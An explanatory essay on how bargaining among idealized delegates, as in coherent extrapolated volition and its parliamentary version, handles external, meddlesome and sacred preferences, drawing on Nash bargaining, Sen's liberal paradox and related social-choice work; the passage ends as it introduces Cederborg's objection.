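# External, meddlesome and sacred preferences in bargaining among idealized value systems

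## Idealized values, bargaining, and preferences about other people

People have wishes about their own lives and about other people's. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want after ideal reflection, rather than on what they ask for. People may still disagree after reflection, so the system would also need a way to settle their differences. One option is to adopt the bargain that well-informed representatives of each person would strike. Bargaining theory works well when two parties each want more for themselves, but it is harder to apply when one party wants the other to live differently, or refuses to trade something away, whatever is offered in return.

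### Extrapolated volition

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if better informed, more reflective and more self-aware. Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates it with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. This example adds only one fact, but extrapolation can go further, to what someone would want after weighing many more arguments, or with better knowledge of their own motives and somewhat more self-control.

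Idealization can change people's wishes about others a good deal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This is an easy case because Fred already disowns his hatred. Yudkowsky would need a different argument to exclude the same wish in a man who approved of his own hatred.

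Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on whatever people's extrapolated volitions agree on. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about.

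The original idea was that the AI should leave a matter alone when people's volitions disagree about it. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would still like different ones.

Standing back works for pizza because each person can eat their own. It doesn't work for the question of whether anyone may raise animals for slaughter, where an AI that stands back has in effect given one side what it wanted. Arbital's page also has a small case of this kind, in which two people want juice and you can carry only one sort. You look for a juice they both like. If you can't find one, you settle for a juice that one likes and the other is lukewarm about, and toss a coin to decide who gets their preference, which is already a rough bargain. Yudkowsky's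 2004 essay had only loose rules for weighing disagreement, and he moved even those out of the starting design before he finished the essay. Later discussions, including a parliamentary version of CEV, used negotiation to fill that gap.

### How the bargain works

Suppose each person or value system has an idealized delegate who knows what the client would want on reflection and negotiates only for that. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a similar setup for one person who is uncertain which of several moral theories is right, with the theories as the bargainers.

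The delegates start from a disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if they reach no agreement. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) formally defines a bargaining problem as a set of possible results together with a disagreement point. Each is written as a list of utilities, with one number per party measuring how well the result suits that party. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing from the set.

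A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Delegates will reject any deal that leaves their client worse off than no deal, and they have no reason to stop while a Pareto improvement is still available. Many possible deals usually survive both tests. The Nash solution picks the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. With utilities u and disagreement utilities d, it maximizes

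(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) showed how this works with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small belongings. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave Bill his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack only 3, and the product would fall to 42.

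Why the product, and not the sum? *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists four conditions that only the Nash solution meets:

- No Pareto improvement remains.
- Parties in symmetrical positions do equally well.
- Striking out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- Neither does changing the scale on which anyone's utility is measured.

The last condition is attractive when the parties are value systems, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a monk cares about his monastery more than a composer cares about her music. The Nash solution doesn't require that comparison.

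The method needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that this point rules out every deal that some party likes less than no deal, and gives more bargaining power to any party that has little to gain from agreeing. In their setting, as with delegates of idealized people, the bargaining is a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the talks broke down, and the theorist has to choose. The options Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider include an outcome in which nothing happens, a point that assigns each party the worst it could get, and the random-dictator baseline, where one delegate, drawn by lot, decides everything.

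Reflection can make the bargaining easier. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* includes a model in which two parties split a single good evenly, for a payoff of one half each. They then refine their values and discover that the good has two components. In the extreme case, each cares about a different component, so each can have everything they want and both payoffs double. This gain depends on the parties wanting different things for themselves. If one of them minds what the other does with their component, the conflict returns.

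### Kinds of preference

Nash said explicitly that he was treating a simple case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. In his example, Bill does not care what Jack does with the bat. All the preferences are personal, meaning they are about one's own life, goods or opportunities. External preferences are about what other people do, get or undergo. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction and, as BLTC Research's *Preference* recounts, used it to argue that external preferences should not count when a society distributes goods and opportunities.

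External preferences are a mixed lot, and four kinds need separate names:

- A protective concern is a wish that someone else not be harmed. A woman hears the man next door beating his son and wants it to stop.
- A meddlesome preference is about matters that belong to another person's own sphere. A man wants the family across the road to give up their religion, though they practise it quietly at home.
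- A spiteful preference is a wish that someone else be worse off, held for its own sake. A baker hopes that her former partner's new shop will fail, in a town too far away to take any of her customers.
- An altruistic preference is a wish that someone else do well. A man hopes his sister gets the job she applied for.

The definition of meddling depends on a prior view of what belongs to whom. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith describes meddling preferences as preferences about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. His example is a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on piles of paperclips. Most liberals would say this is the sect's own business, but they would not say the same of parents who abuse their children in the living room with the blinds drawn. Carlsmith agrees with them about each case, though both involve an outsider objecting to what goes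 on in someone else's house.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a terminal preference for frustrating other people's preferences, meaning one that serves no further goal. A negotiator who threatens harm to get a better price is not spiteful in this sense. The distinction matters in bargaining because a spiteful party minds less if a fight destroys both sides' resources, so it can hold out for more.

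Some preferences are not about any particular person's life. Heller's *Ronald Dworkin, Impersonal-Personal Preferences for Equality of Welfare* quotes Dworkin, who calls these preferences impersonal and gives the example of people who care about the advance of scientific knowledge. Impersonal preferences are neither personal nor external, but they can still compete with both for resources.

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for ordinary goods. Some psychologists call it a "protected value". The term describes how someone holds a value, not whom the value concerns. For example, a widow who would not sell her wedding ring at any price has a sacred value about her own life, while someone who would accept no payment to let an ancient forest be cut down has one about the world.

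Taken literally, such a refusal does not fit Nash's mathematics. His utility theory assumes continuity, meaning that if you rank three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to you as the middle one. For the widow, the best outcome is the ring plus a million dollars, the middle one is the ring alone, and the worst is losing the ring. If she turns down every gamble that carries any risk to the ring, no gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle outcome. She then has no utility function of the kind that the Nash product multiplies.

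In 2004, Yudkowsky responded to a related objection, that CEV could leave inalienable rights up to a majority. He answered that an AI can learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them, and he declined to write a list into the design. He expected that if he tried to list ten, he would get at least three wrong.

### One unit, two parties

A small example shows how external preferences affect a bargain. Two parties, A and B, divide one unit of resources, and both end up with zero if they reach no deal. A's share is s. If both have purely personal preferences, A's utility is s and B's is 1 − s. The Nash product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 1/2, so each gets half.

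Now suppose A spends everything on a way of life that B dislikes, and B loses k for every unit A spends. B's utility becomes (1 − s) − ks, or 1 − (1 + k)s. The delegates maximize

s × [1 − (1 + k)s],

and setting the derivative, 1 − 2(1 + k)s, to zero gives s = 1/(2(1 + k)).

| k | A's share | B's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
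| 9 | 1/20 | 19/20 | 1/2 |

B's utility stays at one half however large k is, so B's dislike makes only A worse off. Rescaling B's utility would not help A, because k is the weight B gives to one thing relative to another. As k grows, A's share approaches zero without reaching it, which is roughly what happens if one models a sacred value as a very large number.

The algebra does not depend on why B objects. When k is 1, A gets a quarter of all resources, half of what the purely personal bargain would have given, even if B objects only out of spite and resents A's having anything at all. This looks too harsh on A if A's way of life is a religion practised in private, which does nothing to anyone else, and far too generous if A uses the resources to beat a child. The child has no delegate and affects the result only because B happens to care.

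Altruism makes k negative. If B gains half a unit of utility from each unit A spends, then k = −1/2 and the formula gives A everything. B is no worse off than before by its own values, but it is odd that B's altruism leads its delegate to bargain away B's entire share.

Other bargaining rules can change A's share, but they don't remove the problem. With k = 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, also gives A a quarter. An equal-gains rule gives A a third, and maximizing the sum of utilities gives A nothing.

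The disagreement point makes a bigger difference. Suppose that without a deal each party keeps half and spends it as it likes. A then starts at 1/2 and B at (1 − k)/2, and any change in the division makes one of them worse off, so the split stays equal for every value of k. The random-dictator baseline gives the same result, since a coin toss over who decides everything gives both parties those same expected utilities. B's objection therefore reduces A's share when the fallback is nothing but has no effect when the fallback is half each, even if B is objecting to the beating of a child.

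In a comment on Arbital's CEV page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a richer future would resolve all of these conflicts. He accepted that much greater wealth would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the world at large. He thought those preferences were the really important ones from an altruistic point of view, and he expected them to conflict almost by necessity, since satisfying any of them takes resources.

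The two-party example supports him. Suppose A and B have a hundred units to divide instead of one, with k = 1 and the fallback still zero. A's share is again a quarter, so A now spends 25 units on the way of life B dislikes, and B loses 25 units of utility over it instead of a quarter of a unit. People can stop competing over comfortable houses once there are enough of them, but extra wealth doesn't resolve B's wish that A live differently, because it also pays for more of what B objects to.

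## The liberal paradox: individual rights against unanimous preference

In the two-party example, A's share shrinks as B's dislike of A's way of life grows. One remedy is to give A a right to live as it likes and let the delegates bargain over everything else. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) proves that even very small rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome should rank higher. This conflict matters for bargaining because delegates keep bargaining until no Pareto improvement is left.

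### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that take in everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and return one ranking for society as a whole. He set conditions for such a rule, which Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, restate along these lines:

- The rule must work for any rankings people might have (unrestricted domain).
- If every person prefers x to y, society must rank x above y (the weak Pareto principle).
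- At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, so that society ranks that pair the way they do (minimal liberalism).

The rule must also avoid cycles, in which society ranks x above y, y above z, and z above x. Every outcome in a cycle ranks below another, so none is best. Sen proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

The rights involved are tiny. Dougherty and Edward give the example of deciding whether you sleep on your back or your belly, with everything else in the world unchanged.

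Sen's proof uses a story about two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude reads it in outcome a, Lewd reads it in outcome b, and nobody reads it in outcome c. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, by the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), spells out the motives. Prude does not want to read the book, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him even more, so he ranks the outcomes c, a, b. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more, so he ranks them a, b, c.

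Options a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. That is Prude's business, so society must follow his preference and rank c above a. Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it, so society must follow Lewd and rank b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle society must rank a above b. Society therefore ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a.

Every choice is open to a complaint. If Lewd reads the book, both men would rather Prude had read it. If Prude reads it, he does something he has a right not to do. If nobody reads it, Lewd goes without a book he has a right to read.

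The two rights here share outcome c, but the paradox can also arise when the rights have no outcome in common. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. The first ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Their rights put w above x and y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w, so the combined ranking is a cycle. If two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

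Many sets of preferences do not produce the paradox. If Prude minded reading the book himself more than he minded Lewd reading it, he would rank the outcomes c, b, a. The two men would then disagree about a and b, so the Pareto principle would not apply. Society could rank b above c above a, and Lewd alone would read the book.

### Gibbard's stronger version

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that somewhat broader rights than Sen's can be inconsistent even without the Pareto principle. Sen made each person decisive over one pair of outcomes, while Gibbard made each person decisive over every pair that differs only in some matter personal to them, which is closer to what people usually mean by a right.

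Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants to match Bob, and Bob wants not to match Ann. Both start in white. Bob would rather wear blue, and it is his shirt, so society must rank that outcome higher. Ann would then rather wear blue too, and it is her shirt, so society must rank both wearing blue higher still. For the same reason, society must favor Bob's switch back to white and then Ann's, which returns them both to white. Society's ranking is therefore circular, even though Ann and Bob disagree about every switch.

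Ann's wish about her own shirt depends on what Bob wears. Gibbard therefore tried a narrower right, which applies only when someone prefers one option whatever other people do. This removes the clash between Ann's right and Bob's, but the conflict with the Pareto principle remains. Prude and Lewd both still have the narrower right, because Prude would rather not read the book whether or not Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read it whether or not Prude does.

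### Blau's test for meddling

In a 1975 article, Julian Blau traced Sen's conflict to people who care more about someone else's affairs than about their own. He compared the strength of two preferences using only a person's ranking of outcomes. If she ranks four outcomes x, p, q, y from best to worst, the gap between x and y contains the gap between p and q, so she prefers x to y more strongly than she prefers p to q. The comparison also works if x and p are the same outcome, or if q and y are, but not both.

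On this test, a person meddles if she opposes someone else's preference over that person's own pair more strongly than she cares about her own pair. Prude ranks the outcomes c, a, b. He opposes Lewd's preference for reading (b over c), and the gap between c and b in his ranking contains the gap between c and a, his own pair. Lewd ranks the outcomes a, b, c. He opposes Prude's preference for not reading (c over a), and the gap between a and c in his ranking contains the gap between b and c, his own pair. Both therefore meddle. When two people each have one pair, a cycle arises only if both meddle, so it is avoided if either cares more about his own pair than about the other's.

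The test suits bargaining among idealized delegates because it does not require comparing the strength of Prude's feelings with Lewd's. But it takes the list of rights as given, so if the list included a father's right to beat his son, a neighbour who cared more about stopping the beatings than about the colour of her own walls would count as a meddler.

In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2006) use a similar idea to cover groups of any size. In their terms, a person's choice of x over y creates a "strong negative externality" if someone else prefers y to x and ranks at least one other outcome between them. They prove that in every cycle produced by rights and unanimity, each person suffers at least one such externality. They conclude that Sen's cycles describe dysfunctional societies in which everyone's choices hurt everyone else, and suggest letting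 people be decisive only when their choice has no such effect, which prevents cycles. They compare this rule to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when someone complains.

Under this repair, a person keeps a right only if nobody else objects strongly. Prude would lose his right not to read the book, because Lewd strongly wants him to read it, and Lewd would lose his right to read it. The measure of strength also depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding an option that someone ranks between x and y can turn a mild objection into a strong one, even though x and y have not changed. Blau's comparison of two pairs does not have that weakness.

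### Limiting which preferences count as unanimous

Sen wanted to keep the rights and limit the Pareto principle. In a 1976 article he suggested that someone who respects other people's rights can have a preference and still not want it to count. The economist Kotaro Suzumura made this idea precise, as Craven (1982) describes in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*. Suzumura's "liberal individual" asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own affairs.

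One such person is enough to prevent the conflict. Suppose Lewd is liberal in this sense. He asks for his preference for b over c to count, because it concerns his own reading. If his preference for a over b also counted, the two together would put a above c, against Prude's wish about Prude's own reading. So he does not ask for that preference to count. Without it, there is no unanimous preference for a over b, and society can rank b above c above a.

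Chang objects that this either overrides people's wishes or leaves nothing to solve. If both men want outcome a, all things considered, and nobody else is affected, it is hard to see what authority an outsider has to discount their wishes. If Lewd declines the trade because he believes in minding his own business, then he does not prefer a to b, all things considered, so the Pareto principle does not apply and no paradox remains. Sen disputed this second point by distinguishing what a person would choose from what would make him happier, and he thought both men might still be happier in a. That distinction matters little in a bargain among extrapolated volitions, because Lewd's delegate represents what Lewd would want on reflection, including any wish to leave Prude alone.

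Craven builds the restraint into people's preferences from the start. If you are liberal towards your neighbour about his socks, you prefer that he wear whichever colour he prefers, yellow or green. You may think yellow socks look better and still be ready, in Craven's example, to lose two teeth in a fight to protect his choice. Craven proves that such views, as long as each person's own are coherent, never contradict one another or the rest of anyone's ranking. Society can then respect personal choices without giving anybody a formal right.

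This approach protects people only as long as others' goodwill lasts. Craven accepts this and considers it realistic, since groups do lose their rights when their opponents gain power. But someone surrounded by meddlers most needs a right, and would not have one under this approach. Reflection might make people more willing to defer to each other about such things, but a designer who assumes that it would has dropped Sen's condition that the rule work for any preferences.

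In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) added that comparing the strength of different people's preferences would not resolve the paradox. Lewd has a claim to decide what he reads because the choice is his own, and that claim would be no weaker if Prude felt more strongly about what Lewd reads. Sen thought a solution would have to set priorities between personal liberty and the overall satisfaction of people's desires, taking into account the trade-offs that people themselves endorse.

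### Waiving rights by contract

Gibbard's own solution was to let people waive their rights. Under his rule, you waive a right if, after you used it, other people's rights and unanimous preferences would leave you no better off than if you had not used it. Prude could use his right to put c above a. But Lewd's right puts b above c, so Prude would end up with b, which he likes less than a. He therefore waives his right, society ranks a above b above c, and Prude reads the book.

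In effect, Prude and Lewd sign a contract that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Chang defends this as the more liberal view of rights, citing the political theorist Brian Barry, who held that a protected sphere exists to keep out unwanted interference, not to stop its owner from trading.

Sen complained that whenever a personal right clashes with the Pareto principle, Gibbard sacrifices the right, so external preferences always win. Chang replied that in these cases a person's external preference overrides only his own personal preference. Prude, for example, cares more about keeping the book from Lewd than about not reading it himself.

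Chang would still leave external preferences out when people disagree about which outcome is better. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found it odd to count these preferences only when people agree. If a reform leaves everyone better off, one of them by only a penny, all preferences count and the reform is an improvement. If that person loses a penny instead, everyone else's external preferences drop out of the calculation. Chang accepts this abrupt change because in the second case somebody may be losing out, however slightly, to satisfy another person's wishes about how others live.

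Chang's argument is a good answer to the charge that the contract is illiberal, but it doesn't settle whether the contract would hold. Saari and Petron credit Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that Prude and Lewd are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To see this, suppose there are enough copies for both to read the book. The table shows how each of them scores each outcome, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with Prude's score first.

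| | Lewd doesn't read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Prude doesn't read | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Prude scores higher by not reading the book and Lewd scores higher by reading it, whatever the other does. Without enforcement, Lewd therefore reads it and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that only Prude read it. If they sign a contract to that effect, each has a reason to break it.

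Saari and Petron point out that cooperation can survive if the same parties face each other repeatedly. Under tit-for-tat, each party begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, so a party that cheats in one round loses the other's cooperation in the next. This works if the game goes on indefinitely and the parties care enough about later rounds. It helps much less with a single settlement of the whole future, because there is no next round.

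Enforcement by a third party also has problems. Sen doubted that Lewd could make sure Prude read the book once he had it. Chang cites Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* as showing that people can manipulate Gibbard's system by cheating. But Chang treats all such difficulties as practical ones, with no bearing on whether the trade would be good if it could be enforced.

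A powerful AI system might be able to enforce a bargain easily, but it would then have to make Prude read a book he does not want to read, because his delegate agreed to it. Chang's defence rests on Prude's own decision to waive his right. A prediction that an idealized Prude would waive it seems a weaker basis, at least until the actual Prude has had a chance to refuse.

### Rights as permitted actions

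Other writers thought Sen had misdescribed rights. On their view, Prude's right not to read the book means that he may put it down and nobody may stop him, and it has nothing to do with how society ranks a and c. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that "the exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world", and he left society to choose among the remaining possibilities. Peter Gärdenfors worked out a formal version in 1981, in which a right lets its holder narrow the set of possible outcomes.

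Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the idea further in the early 1990s by describing rights as the moves open to players in a game. They too used an example about shirts, and the case of Ann and Bob shows why their approach is attractive. Suppose Ann has to dress before she knows what Bob will wear. She picks blue and he turns up in white. She would have preferred both of them in white, which would have meant changing only her own shirt. By Sen's definition, society has failed to respect her preference over a pair of outcomes that is hers to decide. Yet she chose her shirt freely, and most people would say that she had fully exercised her right. There is also no cycle, because nobody has to rank the four outcomes for society.

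This is a better account of having a right, but it does not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. If Prude and Lewd each do as they please, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Saari and Petron quote Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura as finding that the problem persists under "virtually every plausible concept of individual rights" they could think of. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found a version of the problem even for the republican idea of freedom associated with Philip Pettit.

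Sen agreed in his Nobel lecture that his original formulation covered only the opportunity aspect of liberty, which is being able to get what you would choose in your private life. It left out the process aspect, which is being in charge of your own choices. But he thought it just as narrow to look only at process, and people do seem to want both. A man who may choose his own religion is still in charge of that choice when other people's permitted choices have closed every place of worship, but he has lost most of the opportunity to practise it.

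### How often the conflict arises

Sen proved only that some sets of preferences produce a cycle. Blau counted the cases for two people and four outcomes and, according to Dougherty and Edward, found a conflict in 4 of 752 possible configurations. He expected this share to fall as the number of people grew.

Dougherty and Edward used computer simulations to test this and found the opposite. In their main experiment they scattered 50 outcomes at random over a square, gave each person a randomly placed ideal point, and had people prefer whichever outcomes lay closer to it. They then handed out rights over randomly chosen pairs of outcomes and checked whether the result was consistent. Over 500,000 trials, the conflict arose this often:

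| Pairs each person decides | 3 people | 41 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 27.4% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |

In the larger groups, most of the conflict is between people's rights, as in Gibbard's version, and has little to do with unanimity. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs. Everyone agreed on about 432 of them in groups of three, but on fewer than four in groups of 41. Sixty people with rights over 20 pairs each decide 1,200 of the 1,225 pairs between them, so it would be surprising if their decisions were consistent.

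These rights are also unlike real ones because the program assigned pairs at random, so a person could be decisive over two outcomes that differ for everybody. Another experiment is closer to what Sen had in mind. Three people each have one yes-or-no matter of their own, such as how they sleep, which makes eight possible outcomes. The conflict arose in 66.6% of trials. But every ranking of the eight outcomes was equally likely, so the simulated people cared as much, on average, about how the others slept as about how they slept themselves. Few real people are that meddlesome, so the figure is best read as the rate for a population of very heavy meddlers. The true rate depends on how much people meddle.

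Chang notes that one outsider's disapproval of the contract between Prude and Lewd is enough to stop it from being a Pareto improvement, although this does not give the outsider a veto. With billions of delegates, somebody will object to almost any single change, so the Pareto principle will rarely override anyone's right on one isolated question. But delegates can also combine changes into packages and compensate objectors with resources or concessions on other questions, which the simulations did not allow. The more the delegates can trade, the more unanimous improvements there are to find, and some of those will override personal rights.

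### What a bargain can promise

A bargain that counts all preferences and leaves no Pareto improvement available can never end with Lewd reading the book and Prude not reading it, because there is another outcome both men prefer. The outcome depends on the disagreement point. As an example, we can apply the Nash solution to the original story with one copy of the book, assuming that each man values his middle outcome exactly halfway between his best and his worst.

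| If there is no deal | The bargain ends with |
|---|---|
| Each man exercises his rights, so Lewd reads | Prude reading |
| Nobody reads | Nobody reading |
| One man, drawn by lot, decides everything | A coin toss between Prude reading and nobody reading |

Lewd's right still benefits him considerably. He gets his favourite outcome when the right sets the disagreement point, and his worst when the fallback is that nobody reads. But he uses the right to bargain, and he does not read the book in any of the three cases.

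So a bargain can provide both efficiency and personal rights only if people may trade their rights away. It can then guarantee that each person does at least as well, by all of their preferences taken together, as if everyone had exercised their rights. If a designer wants Lewd to be able to read his book and Prude to be left in peace, whatever they feel about each other, the designer has to leave some of their preferences out of the bargain or accept an outcome that both like less.

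## The view that every preference should count

A designer could instead count every preference. Prude's delegate could then bargain over what Lewd reads, and a vegan's delegate could bargain over other people's cattle. The bargaining would determine how far each succeeds.

### The trouble with leaving preferences out

Before a designer can exclude any preferences, someone has to decide which ones should not count, and the parties disagree about that too. A man who wants his neighbors to give up their religion may believe that their souls depend on it. If the designer excludes his preference as meddlesome, the designer has rejected his beliefs before bargaining begins. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected similarly to Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences. According to Chang, Hart thought that ignoring them would be a form of "undercounting", which denies equal concern and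 respect to the people who hold them.

In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) take a person's well-being to include whatever that person values. If someone feels better knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, that feeling counts, just as pleasure in fine wine does. Its weight depends on how much the person cares, not on the analyst's opinion of what people ought to value.

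Yudkowsky's reason has more to do with getting people to agree. In an example on Arbital, two scientists have estimates of the electron's mass that differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. They might still agree to build an AI that works out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, Alice can't expect Carol and Dennis to prefer her extrapolated volition to Bob's, but all four might accept a procedure that counts everyone's.

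A list of excluded preferences is more like the programmed figure, since people can read it and see whether they have lost. This is a good argument against filters that many people would contest. It is weaker against a rule excluding the wish to torture others, because nearly everyone might gladly accept that rule.

### Kaplow and Shavell on fairness

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that any principle of fairness given weight independently of people's well-being will sometimes favour making everyone worse off. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) gives a formal proof, and *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000) explains the argument in words.

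Imagine two legal systems, Fair and Unfair, in which every person is exactly as well off in one as in the other. In Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, wrongdoers pay fines instead, and social insurance covers the victims' losses. If compensation by wrongdoers matters in itself, Fair must rank higher. Suppose Unfair then becomes slightly cheaper to run, and everyone gets a penny from the savings. Fair should still rank higher, because a penny each can't make up for a serious loss of fairness. But everyone is now a penny better off in Unfair, so ranking Fair higher means favoring the system that is worse for everyone.

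The argument requires fairness to be worth more than the smallest gain in well-being, an assumption Kaplow and Shavell call continuity. They point out that this assumption is modest, because it holds even for someone who limits how much well-being fairness can outweigh, as long as they give fairness more than infinitesimal weight.

Chang proposes letting unanimous preference override fairness whenever the two conflict. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this produces circular rankings. Suppose A is perfectly fair, B is somewhat unfair and C is very unfair, but everyone is a little better off in C than in A. Compared with either A or C, B is better for some people and worse for others, so there is no unanimous preference to override fairness. A therefore ranks above B and B above C on fairness, but C ranks above A by unanimous preference. Chang, with Fleurbaey and Tungodden, later objected that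 the general theorem depends on strong assumptions, including the one that rules out such circular rankings. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) thought this missed the point of their article.

The theorem gives less support to counting external preferences than it first seems to, because it starts from a measure of each person's well-being, and a designer can filter preferences before taking that measurement. Kaplow and Shavell allow that someone with a different view of well-being could apply their main arguments to that view. Someone who thinks that Lewd's pleasure in Prude's discomfort is no part of Lewd's well-being can leave it out and still satisfy the theorem. Kaplow and Shavell also note that their framework does not formally forbid giving Jill less because her preferences are objectionable, although they think the spirit of their arguments narrows the plausible options a good deal.

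Their case for counting every preference therefore rests mostly on the claim that an analyst has no business correcting what people value.

### Hare on fanciful cases

The standard objection to counting every preference is that doing so might justify cruelty. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority is present upsets them. If the majority's distress counts, and the majority is large enough, adding up everyone's utility could favour removing the minority.

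Chang quotes the utilitarian R.M. Hare as granting that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, "it ought to be satisfied". But Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. He added that ordinary moral principles have to be simple enough to teach and to use under stress, so they may be poor guides to highly unusual cases. J.J.C. Smart similarly argued that sadism disgusts us because, in our universe, sadists invariably do harm. Kaplow and Shavell likewise expect a sadist's victims to lose more than the sadist gains.

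Chang answers that a desire doesn't need to be especially intense if enough people share it. If a victim loses ten thousand times as much as each persecutor gains, 10,001 persecutors are enough to outweigh the victim. Chang also gives realistic cases, such as a close decision about immigration restrictions that racist preferences could tip.

This answer works against adding up utilities, but less well against a bargain. In a bargain the victim also has a delegate, who can reject any deal that is worse for the victim than no deal, however many persecutors there are. This is an advantage of bargaining, though it protects the victim only if the disagreement point does. Hare's reassurance is also weaker when a superintelligence carries out the agreement. He relied on what actual people want in familiar conditions, and in those conditions no persecutor has had a helper that could find the worst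 possible thing to do to each victim.

### The parliamentary version of CEV

Most people would want some external preferences to count. A vegan's concern for animals is one example, and if the AI ignored all such preferences, it would get no input on behalf of creatures that have no delegates of their own. Arbital argues that vegans and animal-rights activists wouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would get much utility from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

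The group would do this by bargaining in a parliament. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, sketched this idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord, for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the person gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the egoists have a majority and could ignore the utilitarians. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives the egoists a reason to make concessions in exchange for the utilitarians' votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

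In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting" and give an example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 uphold a flat rule against pork. Sixty delegates therefore oppose the pork pie, and ten of those also oppose the linguine. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose it. The ten delegates who care about clams get the outcome they want because the others don't mind much.

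The parliamentary version of CEV applies the same procedure to people. Every living person gets an extrapolated delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the superintelligence should do, as if the vote would be settled by lot. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because the delegates bargain first, and the winning vote may well be for a compromise. But the random-dictator baseline affects the negotiations, because what a delegate will accept in a compromise depends on what would happen if the bargaining failed and each delegate voted for its own favourite.

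### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this arrangement gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He assumes that every delegate represents its client perfectly, to show that the problem doesn't come from errors in extrapolation. He also has the delegates vote just once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes on separate questions can produce circular choices. The argument then runs as follows:

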